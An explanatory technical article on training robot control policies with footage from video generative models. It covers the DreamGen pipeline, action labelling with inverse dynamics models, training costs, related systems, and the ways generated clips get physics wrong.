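# Training Robot Policies on Video from Generative Models

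## What it means to train a robot on generated video

Training a robot on generated video means teaching the program that controls it with footage from a generative model, either in place of recordings of a real robot or mixed in with them. The model takes a photograph of a scene and a sentence such as "water the flowers" and produces a clip of a robot doing so. Researchers took this up because recording a real robot takes a great deal of human time and generating a clip takes little. However, generated clips may not obey physics, and a robot that copies a movement from one may close its gripper on air.

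### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is the learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each moment t, it takes in an observation oₜ (one or more camera images, usually with the robot's joint angles) and an instruction i, and outputs a short run of actions, aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ. Each action sets target joint angles or a target gripper position, and how far the gripper should open. A controller converts these targets into motor commands, the arm moves, the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that follow written instructions and are built on a network that already links pictures to words. This network helps a robot pick out the right cup but helps much less with gripping it, because an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass and friction uncertain,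 as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*.

Robot policies are usually trained by imitation learning. A person teleoperates the robot, steering it through the task with hand controllers or a second arm, while a computer logs the images and commands together. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for a logged image and instruction matches the commands the person gave at that moment. Training doesn't separately test whether an action works, so if an image is paired with a wrong command, the policy learns it as readily as a right one.

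Demonstrations are scarce because a person has to perform each one on real hardware and then put the objects back for the next. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *DreamGen* that people must repeat this work for each new task and each new place. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of seven of the tasks in their own experiments. Policies trained on a narrow range of tasks also do poorly on others. The team trained GR00T N1, Nvidia's VLA for humanoid robots, on nearly 2,900 pick-and-place demonstrations, then tested it on 14 tasks that required other actions, such as pouring or ironing. It averaged 11.2%, which included some partial credit for picking up the object. Those tasks were out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the training data.

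### From video generator to video world model

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, an algorithm takes a real clip x₀ and corrupts it in many small steps. At step k it shrinks the previous version slightly and adds fresh random noise zₖ:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · zₖ

Here βₖ sets how much noise is added at step k, and after enough steps only static remains. A neural network receives the corrupted clip and the step number and predicts the total noise ε that separates the clip from the original. The training loss is the squared error between the actual and predicted noise, ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k)‖². To make a new video, the generator starts from pure static and removes predicted noise step by step until a clip appears. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) describes two refinements that nearly all leading models share.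 They work on a compressed version of the video to reduce computation, and they use a transformer, an architecture that lets distant frames influence one another, which helps an object such as a mug look the same throughout the clip.

The generator also takes the instruction and the opening photograph as inputs. A common technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens their effect. The generator predicts the noise once with these inputs and once without, then amplifies the difference by using (1 + ω) times the first prediction minus ω times the second. A larger ω makes the clip follow the instruction and photograph more closely.

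A video model's training loss has no term for weight, friction or contact, so any physics in its output comes from regularities in the training footage. Mei and colleagues report that, on an unfamiliar task, these models tend to imitate the closest training example.

Web video also contains many more human hands than robot arms. Fine-tuning partly addresses this by continuing the training on footage of the particular robot. The result is a video world model, a video generator adapted to predict what a robot's cameras will see next. In *RoboWM-Bench*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this extra training. They generated clips with Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5, inferred the robot commands behind each clip, and executed those commands in a simulated copy of the scene, with ten starting layouts per task. Averaged over eight tasks, the commands succeeded 5% of the time with the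 original generator and 49% after fine-tuning on only 50 real recordings per task. Wrong object positions and weak grasps still caused many of the failures.

Some video world models are action-conditioned, meaning they take the robot's commands as input instead of a written instruction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes one built from Google's Veo 2 generator, which takes the current image and a list of future robot poses and predicts the frames that would follow. Its clips show where specific commands lead, rather than how a task described in an instruction might go. The term "world model" is used more loosely. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", while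 the researcher Yann LeCun reserves it for something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

### How it differs from a physics simulator

Roboticists could already make artificial experience with physics simulators, which compute motion from explicit equations of mechanics, given the shape, mass and friction of every object in the scene. Simulators and video models have nearly opposite weaknesses.

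| | Hand-built physics simulator | Video world model |
|---|---|---|
| Visual realism | Depends on object models and lighting that engineers prepare; a gap from real camera images usually remains | Close to camera footage, including cloth and liquids |
| Physical guarantees | Motion follows the programmed equations, which simplify contact and soft materials | None: objects can vanish, change shape or move untouched |
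| Action labels | Exact, because the simulator executed the commands it logged | Absent from clips made from an instruction; known for an action-conditioned model, but the outcome is only a prediction |
| Engineering cost | High for each new scene and object | A photograph and a sentence per scene, after expensive training |

A simulator doesn't guarantee accurate results for every task. Jiang and colleagues took 70 successful and 70 failed attempts by a real arm and replayed the same commands in simulated copies of the scenes, and every outcome matched. But those tasks involved drawers, plates and other fairly rigid objects, and Mei and colleagues identify deformable objects as a weakness of simulators. Simulated outcomes are therefore reliable for tasks like picking up a block but doubtful for tasks like folding a shirt.

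Some companies are trying to reduce the engineering work that simulation requires while keeping its equations. World Labs, the company Li founded, brought in the simulation firm SceniX in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes SceniX's method as turning real robots, rooms and interactions into reusable simulations.

### Four uses

The most direct way to use a video world model is to generate training clips. Suppose a household robot has plenty of demonstrations of tidying toys and none of watering plants. An engineer photographs the windowsill, types the instruction and generates a few hundred clips. The clips don't include robot commands, so the engineer uses an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that infers which robot actions took place between two video frames. The inferred actions are called pseudo-actions because no robot executed them. The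 policy then trains on the images and pseudo-actions as if a person had recorded them. DreamGen works this way. A physical error in a clip can carry over into its action labels.

A policy can also practise inside an action-conditioned model. A policy learning to load a dishwasher sends its commands to the generator, receives the predicted camera image, and uses it to choose its next commands. Failed attempts break no real plates. An automatic judge scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The risk is that the policy may settle on movements that score well only because the generator predicts their consequences wrongly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify that policy, because training has already optimised the policy against the errors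 an audit would need to find.

Video prediction can also be part of the policy itself. To fold a towel, the robot generates a short video of the towel being folded from its current position, works out movements that would produce that video, and makes them. A flawed prediction can therefore affect the robot's movements within moments. The experiments in *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) suggest that learning to generate video makes imitation learning more robust, and it lets a policy learn partly from video without action labels. The experiments covered a limited set of simulated benchmarks and one real robot, and the computation required for video diffusion remained a major obstacle to running it on hardware. Policies that learn to predict future video and robot actions together are now called world action models (WAMs).

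The remaining use of generated video is to test policies. Suppose a firm has three versions of a table-clearing policy and wants to know which one to install. On real hardware, someone has to reset the table, watch and keep score for every rollout (a complete attempt at the task). With an action-conditioned model, engineers can start all three versions from the same photographs and count the successes in the generated video. The Gemini Robotics Team built its Veo model for this purpose. Mei and colleagues caution that success rates in generated video do not always match real ones, and that the method is mostly useful for ranking policies against each other. Even the ranking could be wrong if the model shows a slipping cup being lifted anyway.

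### How the field got here

Robots were acting on predicted video well before generators could make convincing footage. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten robot arms make 50,000 attempts at pushing objects around in bins, and trained a network to predict the images that would follow a series of gripper commands. A user marked a point on an object and where it should go. The system predicted the results of many command sequences, executed the first command of the most promising one, then took a new image and replanned. This approach became known as visual foresight. In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with diffusion. Their system, UniPi, generated a video plan from the current image and a written goal, then inferred the actions with a small inverse dynamics model.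 UniSim, from the same year, took actions as input and returned video, and Genie (2024) offered similar control after training on video without recorded actions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, list both among the representative designs. In 2025, DreamGen used the generator offline to make training data, so the robot never had to wait for it. By late 2026 researchers were pursuing all four uses, and the debate had shifted from image quality to usefulness. Wang and colleagues call a model "actionable" only if its predictions measurably improve a decision or a policy, compared with the same system working without them on an equal computing budget.

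### Looking right and working

That stricter standard addresses a problem common to all of this work. A clip can look right and still show a movement that would fail. Alibaba's Wan 2.6, the strongest generator overall in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, produced a clip in which fingers touch an object without gripping it, but the object still rises towards the plate. The movement failed when executed in the simulator. Across the eight robot tasks, commands recovered from Wan 2.6's clips succeeded 22.5% of the time, yet clips from all the generators compared scored close to the maximum on PAI-Bench, a widely used test of how plausible a video looks.

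Most of the failures probably originate in the generated clips rather than in the inverse dynamics model (IDM) that turns video into commands. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same IDM on recordings of real, successful attempts, the recovered commands completed the task 95.7% of the time. However, the IDM may make more errors on a generated arm with distorted joints than on a real arm.

The mismatch also appears in other generators and other years. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) had already questioned whether visual quality scores predict success at controlling a robot, and Mei and colleagues read its results as showing that they generally do not. The newest models are better, but their output still needs checking. In *RoboProbe* (2026), Yang, Ni and colleagues had people label generated robot videos for five kinds of physical violation. On average, each kind appeared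 in 28.1% of the clips from the best of five generators, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano, so the share of its clips with at least one violation is higher.

Part of the reason is that a gripper in front of a cup overlaps it in the camera image whether or not the two touch, and a firm grasp may differ from a near miss by only a few pixels. When the cup then rises, a viewer, or an automatic judge working from a handful of frames, infers that the robot is holding it. If the gripper actually missed, a policy trained on the clip learns the command that goes with the image, which is to raise the arm while the fingers hold nothing.

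## Turning generated clips into training data

A clip can't train a policy until every frame has a robot action attached to it. The best-known way to attach these actions is the DreamGen pipeline from Jang and colleagues, which adapts a video generator to the robot, prompts the generator with photographs and instructions, infers the actions in each clip, and trains a policy on the labelled clips. Later systems mostly keep this order and change one or two steps. In DreamGen's most ambitious experiment, a Fourier GR1 humanoid had to water flowers and open a microwave, although every recording of the robot showed it picking things up and putting them down in a single lab.

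### Adapting the generator to the robot

For most experiments the team used Wan 2.1, an earlier version of Alibaba's generator. According to an automatic judge, none of Wan's test clips showed the instruction being carried out before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on recordings of the robot, 48% to 77% did, depending on the test set.

A video generator fine-tuned for long on a few thousand similar clips can lose what it learned from web video. That would ruin the experiment, because no recording shows the GR1 watering a plant, and the generator has to learn what watering looks like from web video.

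To limit this forgetting, Jang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them, whereas LoRA freezes each original matrix W, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the correction. The team set both to 4, so the scale factor α/r was 1. For a 1,500 by 1,500 matrix, this trains 12,000 new numbers and leaves the original 2.25 million unchanged. A correction this small can teach the generator what the robot looks like and how its joints bend, with less risk of overwriting what it has already learned.

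How long to train the video generator has to be found by trial and error. The team made 5 passes over 49,895 recordings of a Franka arm from DROID, a public dataset, but 75 passes over 2,884 GR1 recordings and 200 over a few dozen of the SO-100, a cheap hobbyist arm. They tracked how well the generated clips followed instructions and how physically plausible they looked, and found that the best amount of training differed for each pairing of generator and dataset.

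After training only on DROID, a broad dataset recorded on the same type of robot, the generator adapted well to the team's own lab but got fine details such as grasping wrong. The team therefore fine-tuned it again on 8 to 11 recordings of each target task. They did the same for the GR1's harder tasks, including hammering and folding a towel. Anyone repeating this work will probably need a few recordings of each target task that depends on a precise grip.

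Some robots have several cameras, and their views have to agree. Jang and colleagues tiled the left, right and wrist views into a two-by-two grid with one black square and fine-tuned the generator on the grid as if it were a single video.

### Choosing first frames and instructions

Each prompt consists of a first frame and an instruction. The first frame sets the room, the objects and their positions, so much of the variety in the finished dataset depends on it. For tasks on real robots, the researchers repeatedly moved the target object and photographed the scene. For the new environments, they photographed ten unfamiliar places and collected no robot recordings there. They wrote the instructions for new behaviours by hand.

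Someone still has to move the objects for each photograph. Jang and colleagues listed this as a limitation of the method and suggested that image-editing models could vary the photographs automatically. A 2026 system later did this.

### Inferring the actions

By default, DreamGen labels the clips with an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which takes two frames, oₜ and oₜ₊ₕ, and predicts the sequence of H actions that took the robot from the first to the second.

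The inverse dynamics model (IDM) has an easier job than a policy because it receives an image of the result and only has to recover the movement, whereas a policy must decide what to do next. Its inputs include no instruction or joint readings, so that it learns how the robot moves and nothing about the task. This is why an IDM trained only on pick-and-place recordings could label clips of hammering and pouring.

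Its training objective, flow matching, closely resembles the noise-removal training of video generators. The algorithm takes a real run of actions a and blends it with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

aτ = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ε

The network receives the blend and the two frames, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the true actions. To label a clip, it starts from pure noise and moves it step by step in the predicted direction until it becomes a sequence of actions.

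The IDM then moves along the clip in a sliding window. If H were 16, it would predict the 16 actions between frames 0 and 16, then the 16 between frames 1 and 17. Each starting frame gets its own sequence of actions, as the policy's training requires.

An IDM needs recordings of the same robot with its true commands, a requirement avoided by using latent actions, which are learned codes for the change between two frames. To learn these codes, one network compresses the current frame and a later one into a short code, and another tries to rebuild the later frame from the current frame and the code. The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so it comes to represent what changed. DreamGen used a latent action model called LAPA, which compares frames one second apart. LAPA trained on about 5,700 hours of video of many robots and people, none of which needed action labels.

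Motor controllers can't execute latent actions, so a policy trained on them also needs real recordings to connect them to movements. In simulated tests where the training data also included real data, Jang and colleagues found that latent actions and IDM labels helped by similar amounts. They chose the IDM as the default because it allows training on generated clips alone and because they had enough recordings of every robot to train one. They consider learning new behaviours on a robot with no recordings an open problem.

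The quality of the video limits the accuracy of both kinds of label. When the team replayed IDM actions on a simulated GR1, most of the problems came from the clips, which is consistent with the RoboWM-Bench result.

### Training the policy on the labelled clips

A recording of a real robot includes its state, chiefly the joint angles its sensors measure at every moment. A generated clip has no such record because no physical arm moved. Most policies still expect a state as input, so Jang and colleagues filled it with zeros after they saw no harm from this in preliminary tests. They suggested that a future IDM could infer the state as well.

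GR00T N1 can control several kinds of robot, using separate small networks to translate each robot's actions into and out of a shared core. The team treated the generated clips as if they came from a different robot, so the core could learn from both real and generated data while the real robot's translation networks never trained on zeros or inferred labels. GR00T N1 gained more from generated clips than the two other policies the team tried, and they suspect this separation is the reason.

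The zeros may have helped. On the SO-100, policies trained on generated clips as well as real data relied less on joint readings and more on the camera. They were also less likely to freeze in the starting position, a common failure of policies trained only on real data.

When real recordings of a task existed, DreamGen used co-training, which means training one policy on a fixed mix of real and generated data. Half the examples came from each source. For a GR1 task with 10 real demonstrations and 300 generated clips, each demonstration therefore came up 30 times as often as each clip. Sampling evenly from the pooled data would have cut the real share to about 3%, and most training examples would have had inferred labels. For new behaviours there were no real recordings, so the policy trained only on generated clips.

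### How well it worked

The table shows results on physical robots. All of them are for GR00T N1, with and without DreamGen's clips.

| Test | Real demonstrations per task | Generated clips per task | Score without clips | Score with clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 10 (25 for folding) | 300 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 10 | 100 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 10 and 13 | 40 and 50 | 21% | 45.5% |
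| GR1, 14 new behaviours in the familiar lab | None | 50 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| GR1, 13 tasks in unfamiliar environments | None | 50 | 0% | 28.5% |

The percentages for the GR1 and the SO-100 are average scores that include partial credit, so 43.2% doesn't mean that the robot completed new tasks 43% of the time. For example, picking up the hammer earned half a point, and hitting the nail earned a full one. On some tasks, the robot could earn full marks for less than the task's name suggests. For "light candle" it had to pick up the lighter and bring it near the candle, and for "use vacuum" it had to pick up the vacuum and make a sweeping motion. Partial credit applied to both policies, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

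Scores on the new behaviours also varied widely. Hitting a keyboard rose from 0% to 90% and watering flowers from 50% to 95%, while closing a lunchbox reached only 10% and lighting the candle 15%. In the unfamiliar environments, the policy trained without clips scored zero, even though grabbing the object earned half a point. That policy had no examples of those places, so the comparison doesn't show how many real demonstrations the 50 clips replaced.

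The first three tests are more informative on that point because the team also trained policies on all the real data they had collected. With 100 demonstrations per task, the GR1 scored 69% and the Franka about 57%, compared with 46.4% and 37% from 10 demonstrations plus generated clips. The mixture did better only on the SO-100, by 45.5% to 38%, and that lead came entirely from a tic-tac-toe task. The full set of real demonstrations did better on the other task, picking strawberries. The SO-100's "10 and 13 demonstrations" were also long recordings of repeated motions, which the team cut into 68 and 44 examples to fine-tune the generator.

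The team ran only 10 rollouts of each policy on each task, so the Franka result was 11 successes in 30 attempts compared with 7. Adding generated clips also lowered the success rate of Diffusion Policy, a smaller policy without GR00T N1's pre-training, from 35% to 15% at hammering, although its average over the four GR1 tasks rose from 22% to 27%.

A larger experiment used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, where the team could vary the amount of data. They generated 240,000 clips, about 10,000 per task.

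| Recorded demonstrations per task | Recordings only | Recordings plus 240,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Generated clips helped at every level of recorded data. Each doubling of the number of clips added about the same number of points, so later gains required many more clips. Using all 240,000 clips with 100 recordings per task added about 8 points, while tripling the recordings to 300 added 17.5.

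Nearly three quarters of the improvement at 300 recordings came from the eight pick-and-place tasks, whose average rose from 22.5% to 39.9%. The score for opening a single door fell from 59% to 47%.

The 20.6% from generated clips alone lies between the results for 30 and 100 recordings per task. The policy still learned indirectly from human demonstrations, because the generator had trained on 1,200 of them from RoboCasa, an average of 50 per task. The result is still encouraging because it means the clips and their inferred labels preserved enough of the original movements to be useful.

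### What the clips cost

Generating the 240,000 RoboCasa clips took 54 hours on 1,500 Nvidia L40 GPUs. That is 81,000 GPU-hours, or about 20 GPU-minutes per clip. At that rate, the 50 clips for one new behaviour would take about 17 GPU-hours, and the 300 for one GR1 task about 100. A small lab could afford either. The 10,000 clips per task in RoboCasa would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, which is a serious expense for an 8-point gain. These figures would change with clip length and resolution.

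Generating clips has since become faster. A diffusion generator's compute grows in proportion to its number of noise-removal steps, and distillation reduces that number by training a second network to cover several steps in one. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cut Wan's sampling from 48 steps to 6 while keeping competitive quality. *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined single-step generation with lower-precision arithmetic and a more efficient form of attention, the operation that relates different parts of the video to one another. Together these changes made its generator more than 50 times faster than standard diffusion models. A 50-fold speed-up would cut DreamGen's 20 minutes per clip to about 24 seconds. Below that, taking photographs and checking clips probably cost more than GPU time.

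### Changing the picture and keeping the actions

GigaBrain-0 is a VLA from the company GigaAI, and its authors attack the labelling problem from another direction. One of its data sources works as DreamGen does, with a photograph, an instruction and an IDM. Four others start from a movement that is already known, and use the generator mainly to change how the scene looks:

- **Restyling real recordings.** The system extracts a depth map and an outline drawing from each frame of a real recording, then generates about ten new versions with different materials, colours and lighting. The robot's movement stays the same, so its recorded actions still apply.
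- **Moving the camera.** Using depth, the system projects the original frames into a new viewpoint and has a generator fill in the parts that the first camera couldn't see. It then recalculates the joint angles so that the hand stays in the right place.
- **Restyling simulations.** A physics simulator supplies the movement and the exact commands, and the generator makes the images look real. Engineers can also place objects wherever they like.
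- **Replacing human hands.** Starting from first-person video of people working, the system masks out the hands, uses the recorded wrist positions as targets for a robot arm, calculates the joint angles and draws the arm into the scene.

These clips avoid IDM labelling errors because no IDM is involved. A hallucinated grasp is also less of a danger when a real robot or a simulator has already performed the movement. However, restyling a recording of towel folding only gives more towel folding, whereas DreamGen's recipe can produce behaviours that nobody recorded. The human-hand method does add new behaviours, but a robot's gripper may not be able to hold what a hand held.

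Ye and colleagues then tested how much generated data to use. They took 50 real demonstrations of a task, all recorded under one condition, and varied α, the probability that a training example came from the generated set, from 0 to 90%.

In the first test, every demonstration showed a white garment, and the robot had to fold ten garments, nine in other colours and textures, five times each. Success reached nearly 70% when half the examples were generated and passed 80% at higher shares. In a table-clearing task, the bowls were in the same place in all 50 demonstrations. Adding restyled simulations with other layouts raised success above 90% on ten layouts when α was 75%. In a third test, which changed the camera position, success passed 80% with 90% generated data.

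These shares are much higher than DreamGen's 1:1, probably because the labels came from known movements and were less risky to rely on. Copying a 90% share into a pipeline that depends on an IDM would be unwise. The tests also varied the same things as the generated clips, so they show that a policy can learn to ignore colour or camera angle from generated footage, but not that it learned any new movement. GigaBrain-0 also beat π0, a widely used VLA, by 10 to 30 points on several household tasks, but it had depth images and extra reasoning training as well, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of generated data.

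Its successor uses generated data more sparingly. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a training set of 37,257 hours, including 4,153 hours (11%) from a world model. All of the generated data extends real interaction recordings to new scenes and visual conditions. Real robots supplied 55% of the total hours, and people using hand-held grippers supplied 22%.

### Editing the first frame

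RLDX-1, a VLA from the company RLWRLD, stays closer to DreamGen. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted more data for humanoids with five-fingered hands, which are difficult to teleoperate. Clips generated from the original first frames and instructions were too similar to their existing recordings, so they set out to vary both inputs.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, generates new instructions. It splits each existing instruction into a behaviour, an object, a destination and the hand to use, then recombines these parts. Some combinations make no sense in a given scene, so a second method starts with a skill such as pouring or pushing. It either keeps the skill and changes the object or location, or swaps in another skill the robot could perform there.

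FLUX.2, an image-editing model, creates the first frames by changing the table, target object, lighting or background in a photograph. An outline drawing of the original photograph constrains the edit, so the scene keeps its structure and the robot starts from a plausible position. The video generator then animates the edited picture, and an IDM labels the resulting clip. Some clips go through another restyling that changes textures and colours but not movement, so the labels remain valid. The team filters the videos and labels before training.

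They added 150,000 generated episodes to a pre-training set of about 1.5 million, roughly the same share as in GigaBrain-0.7. They then used another 72,000 generated episodes to specialise the policy for ALLEX, a humanoid with 48 independently moving joints. In this stage, they sampled real and generated episodes equally.

Missing state was a bigger problem for ALLEX than for DreamGen because the ALLEX policy also takes the torque in each joint as input, which helps it judge how hard it is pressing or how much a cup weighs. Generated clips could widen the range of scenes and tasks, but video contains no torque readings, so everything the policy learned about force came from the team's own recordings of the robot.

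Kim and colleagues measured the effect of generated data by pre-training versions of the policy on the same real GR-1 recordings and varying amounts of generated data, always sampling the two sources 1:1. They fine-tuned each version on 1,000 demonstrations per task and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Success was 41.0% with no generated data, 45.6% with a quarter of it, 46.6% with half and 50.1% with all of it, so half of the gain came from the first quarter of the data. The 1,200 attempts per version make this much firmer evidence than DreamGen's tests on real robots. The results also show that generated data can still help a policy that later trains on plenty of demonstrations.

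### Changing the generator or the labels

*EVA* (2026) trains the generator further, with a reward based on the actions an IDM infers from its clips, so that the clips are more likely to show movements a robot could carry out. To compare the original and retrained generators, the researchers produced the same amount of data with each and fine-tuned the same policy, π0.5, on each set. Average success on three simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each, rose from 54.3% to 63.7%. All three tasks improved, although success at placing one object to the right of another reached only 26%. Only the generator differed, so the gain must have come from better clips.

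The IDM can't infer the movement of an arm that is out of view, and a camera close to the work often cuts off much of the arm. *StableIDM* (2026) presents an IDM designed for such frames. A π0.5 policy scored 35.3% when trained on the full set of real data alone and 52.9% when generated clips labeled by this IDM were added. This comparison supports using generated clips, but it doesn't separate the contribution of the new IDM from that of the extra video.

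Another option is to generate the actions together with the video, which removes the separate labelling step. The model in *VAG* (2026) does this after training on 131 real recordings. A π0.5 policy pre-trained on the generated examples and then fine-tuned on 20 real recordings succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts at moving tableware with a real robot, against 7 of 20 for a policy trained on the 20 recordings alone. The generator had learned from 131 recordings, however, so a policy trained directly on all 131 would have been a fairer baseline.

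## What generated footage gets physically wrong

A clip can look right and still be physically wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating coherence over time from consistency with a world. Footage is coherent when each frame differs only slightly from the one before, but it is consistent only if some possible sequence of objects, positions and forces could have produced every frame. A mug that slowly shrinks while a hand carries it is coherent but inconsistent, because no real mug does this.

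### Six kinds of error

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints with limited ranges of motion. A video generator has no built-in model of these constraints and only produces pixels that resemble an arm, so a forearm may lengthen by a few centimetres as it reaches across a table, an elbow may bend past its limit, or a finger may pass through the handle of a mug. A generator that was not trained on a particular robot may not show a robot at all. Jang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically for judging clips from such generators, and its first instruction is to fail any clip that contains human hands.

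In generated footage, a gripper can appear to hold a cup that is actually behind it. In *RoboScape*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the depth in generated robot clips with the depth in real ones. The average relative error was 0.36 for their own generator and between 0.44 and 0.76 for the four others they tested. These averages cover the whole picture, but a grasp depends on the few centimetres around the fingertips.

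Objects also change when nothing should change them. A rigid box may sag, a towel may fold before the fingers reach it, or an apple may change colour as it passes behind the robot's hand. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 generators and variants for these errors. An automatic judge compared frames half a clip apart, checking the shape, material, size and colour of the object the robot was handling. Scores ranged from 10 out of 100 for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos to 92 for Happy Horse, a commercial generator from Alibaba.

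An object can keep its shape and still move wrongly. A dropped object's vertical position follows y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + ½gt², with y measured downwards, so its acceleration should be constant and point down. MiraBench includes a program that tracks the object's centre, fits a curve to each stretch of its path, and checks the direction, size and steadiness of the acceleration. It also looks for signs of impact, such as a sudden loss of speed on landing. No generator scored above 25.5 out of 100, and Happy Horse scored 12.7. A video can earn up to 10 points just for showing a recognisable scene in which something moves. The program works on a flat image, where perspective can distort a correct path, so the low scores probably overstate the problem somewhat.

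Small timing errors at the moment of contact matter more than larger errors, though few viewers will notice if a cup starts to rise two frames before the fingers close. Force is even harder to get right, because video doesn't record it. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) extended several generators to predict touch-sensor readings as well as images, then tested policies built on them in a simulator. Genie Envisioner, a generator made for robots, predicted the touch images more accurately than Vidar on one standard measure of similarity, 0.46 to 0.28. But its policy never inserted an HDMI plug, while Vidar's succeeded 70% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to details such as when contact begins and how the force changes, which barely affect a whole-image score. The policies built on all three generators tested, including Wan 2.2, failed every attempt at lifting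 a bottle, while a policy without a world model succeeded 80% of the time.

Success bias is a video world model's tendency to show success for actions that would fail. For example, a robot opens its fingers halfway to the shelf, but the clip still shows the apple reaching the shelf. Each frame may look fine, so the error only becomes visible when someone compares the clip with the commands given to the generator.

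### Why generators make these errors

In RoboScape, Shang and colleagues identify the root cause of generators' physical errors as learning by reproducing training footage. Suppose the gap between a fingertip and a cup takes up 60 pixels in a 640 by 480 frame, or about one pixel in 5,000. A loss averaged over the whole frame barely changes if the gap disappears, although the gap determines whether the grasp works.

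RoboScape tried to reduce physical errors by training its generator on two more tasks: predicting depth and tracking moving points on objects from frame to frame. Together, the tasks didn't improve depth, with an average error of 0.360 with both and 0.357 with neither. Removing only point tracking lowered the error to 0.342. Point tracking did make the clips depend more strongly on the robot's commands, raising RoboScape's measure of this from 2.95 to 3.34.

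A second cause lies in the data. People who record demonstrations usually discard failed attempts, so a generator sees a cup and a reaching arm followed, almost every time, by a lifted cup. In MiraBench, Yang and colleagues describe the result as a product of two parts:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action)

The prior is what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual is the adjustment for the particular action. When the prior is strong and the residual is weak, a command to open the gripper too early barely changes the generated clip.

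*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of why ordinary training allows a model to ignore the action. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores it. The two make identical predictions on every training example, so their training losses are equal. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly without learning what a different action would have done. Whether this happens depends on the network and on how much it learns from related situations.

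The third cause is that generators handle unfamiliar cases by imitating similar training examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* with simulated videos of simple shapes that moved, fell and collided. Their models predicted motion accurately within the range of the training data and improved at new combinations of familiar elements with more data, but they failed on speeds and sizes outside that range. In one experiment the training balls all moved fast, some to the left and some to the right. When given a slow ball rolling right, a model sometimes made it reverse, apparently because a fast ball rolling left was the closest match in the training data. The models also gave more weight to colour than to size, speed or shape when matching new cases to training examples.

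Those models had learned only from toy videos. Generators pretrained on web video have seen far more examples, which is presumably why DreamGen's could show a humanoid watering flowers. But larger models have not removed the problem. In MiraBench, increasing Nvidia's DreamDojo generator from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters raised its object consistency score from 21 to 39 but lowered its score for showing failures when actions should fail from 49 to 13.

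### How researchers score generators

The earlier tests dealt with everyday physics. For *VideoPhy* (2024), Bansal, Lin and colleagues had people judge clips generated from short captions about solids and liquids interacting. The best generator matched both the caption and physical common sense in at most about 40% of clips. The team also trained an automatic judge, VideoCon-Physics, on these ratings. *Do Generative Video Models Learn Physical Principles from Watching Videos?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that gives a generator the opening of a filmed event and compares where and when things move in its clip with the real footage. A score of 100 means that the clip is as close to the real footage as a second take of the same event. The best generator scored under a third of that, and scores had no relation to how realistic a clip looked. These results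 are for generators from 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

Jang and colleagues' DreamGen Bench tests four video generators, before and after fine-tuning, on a simulated Franka arm and on GR1 scenes with new objects, behaviours or places. The instruction score is the share of clips in which the robot completes the requested task. The physics score is supposed to average the ratings of VideoCon-Physics and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. The team then trained policies on about 7,000 clips from each generator. Policies trained on clips from higher-scoring generators tended to do better in the RoboCasa kitchen.

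This evidence is weaker than it appears. Half of the generators had no fine-tuning and mostly scored at or near zero on following instructions, so the trend may largely reflect the difference between fine-tuned generators and the rest. The published physics scores are also suspect, because for all four fine-tuned generators on all four test sets, the physics score equals the average of two instruction scores, one from Qwen and one from human raters. For example, Tencent's Hunyuan scored 8.3 and 81.3 for instructions on the RoboCasa clips, and its physics score is 44.8. Sixteen such matches can't be a coincidence, so the table probably contains an error, and its physics column shouldn't be used to compare generators.

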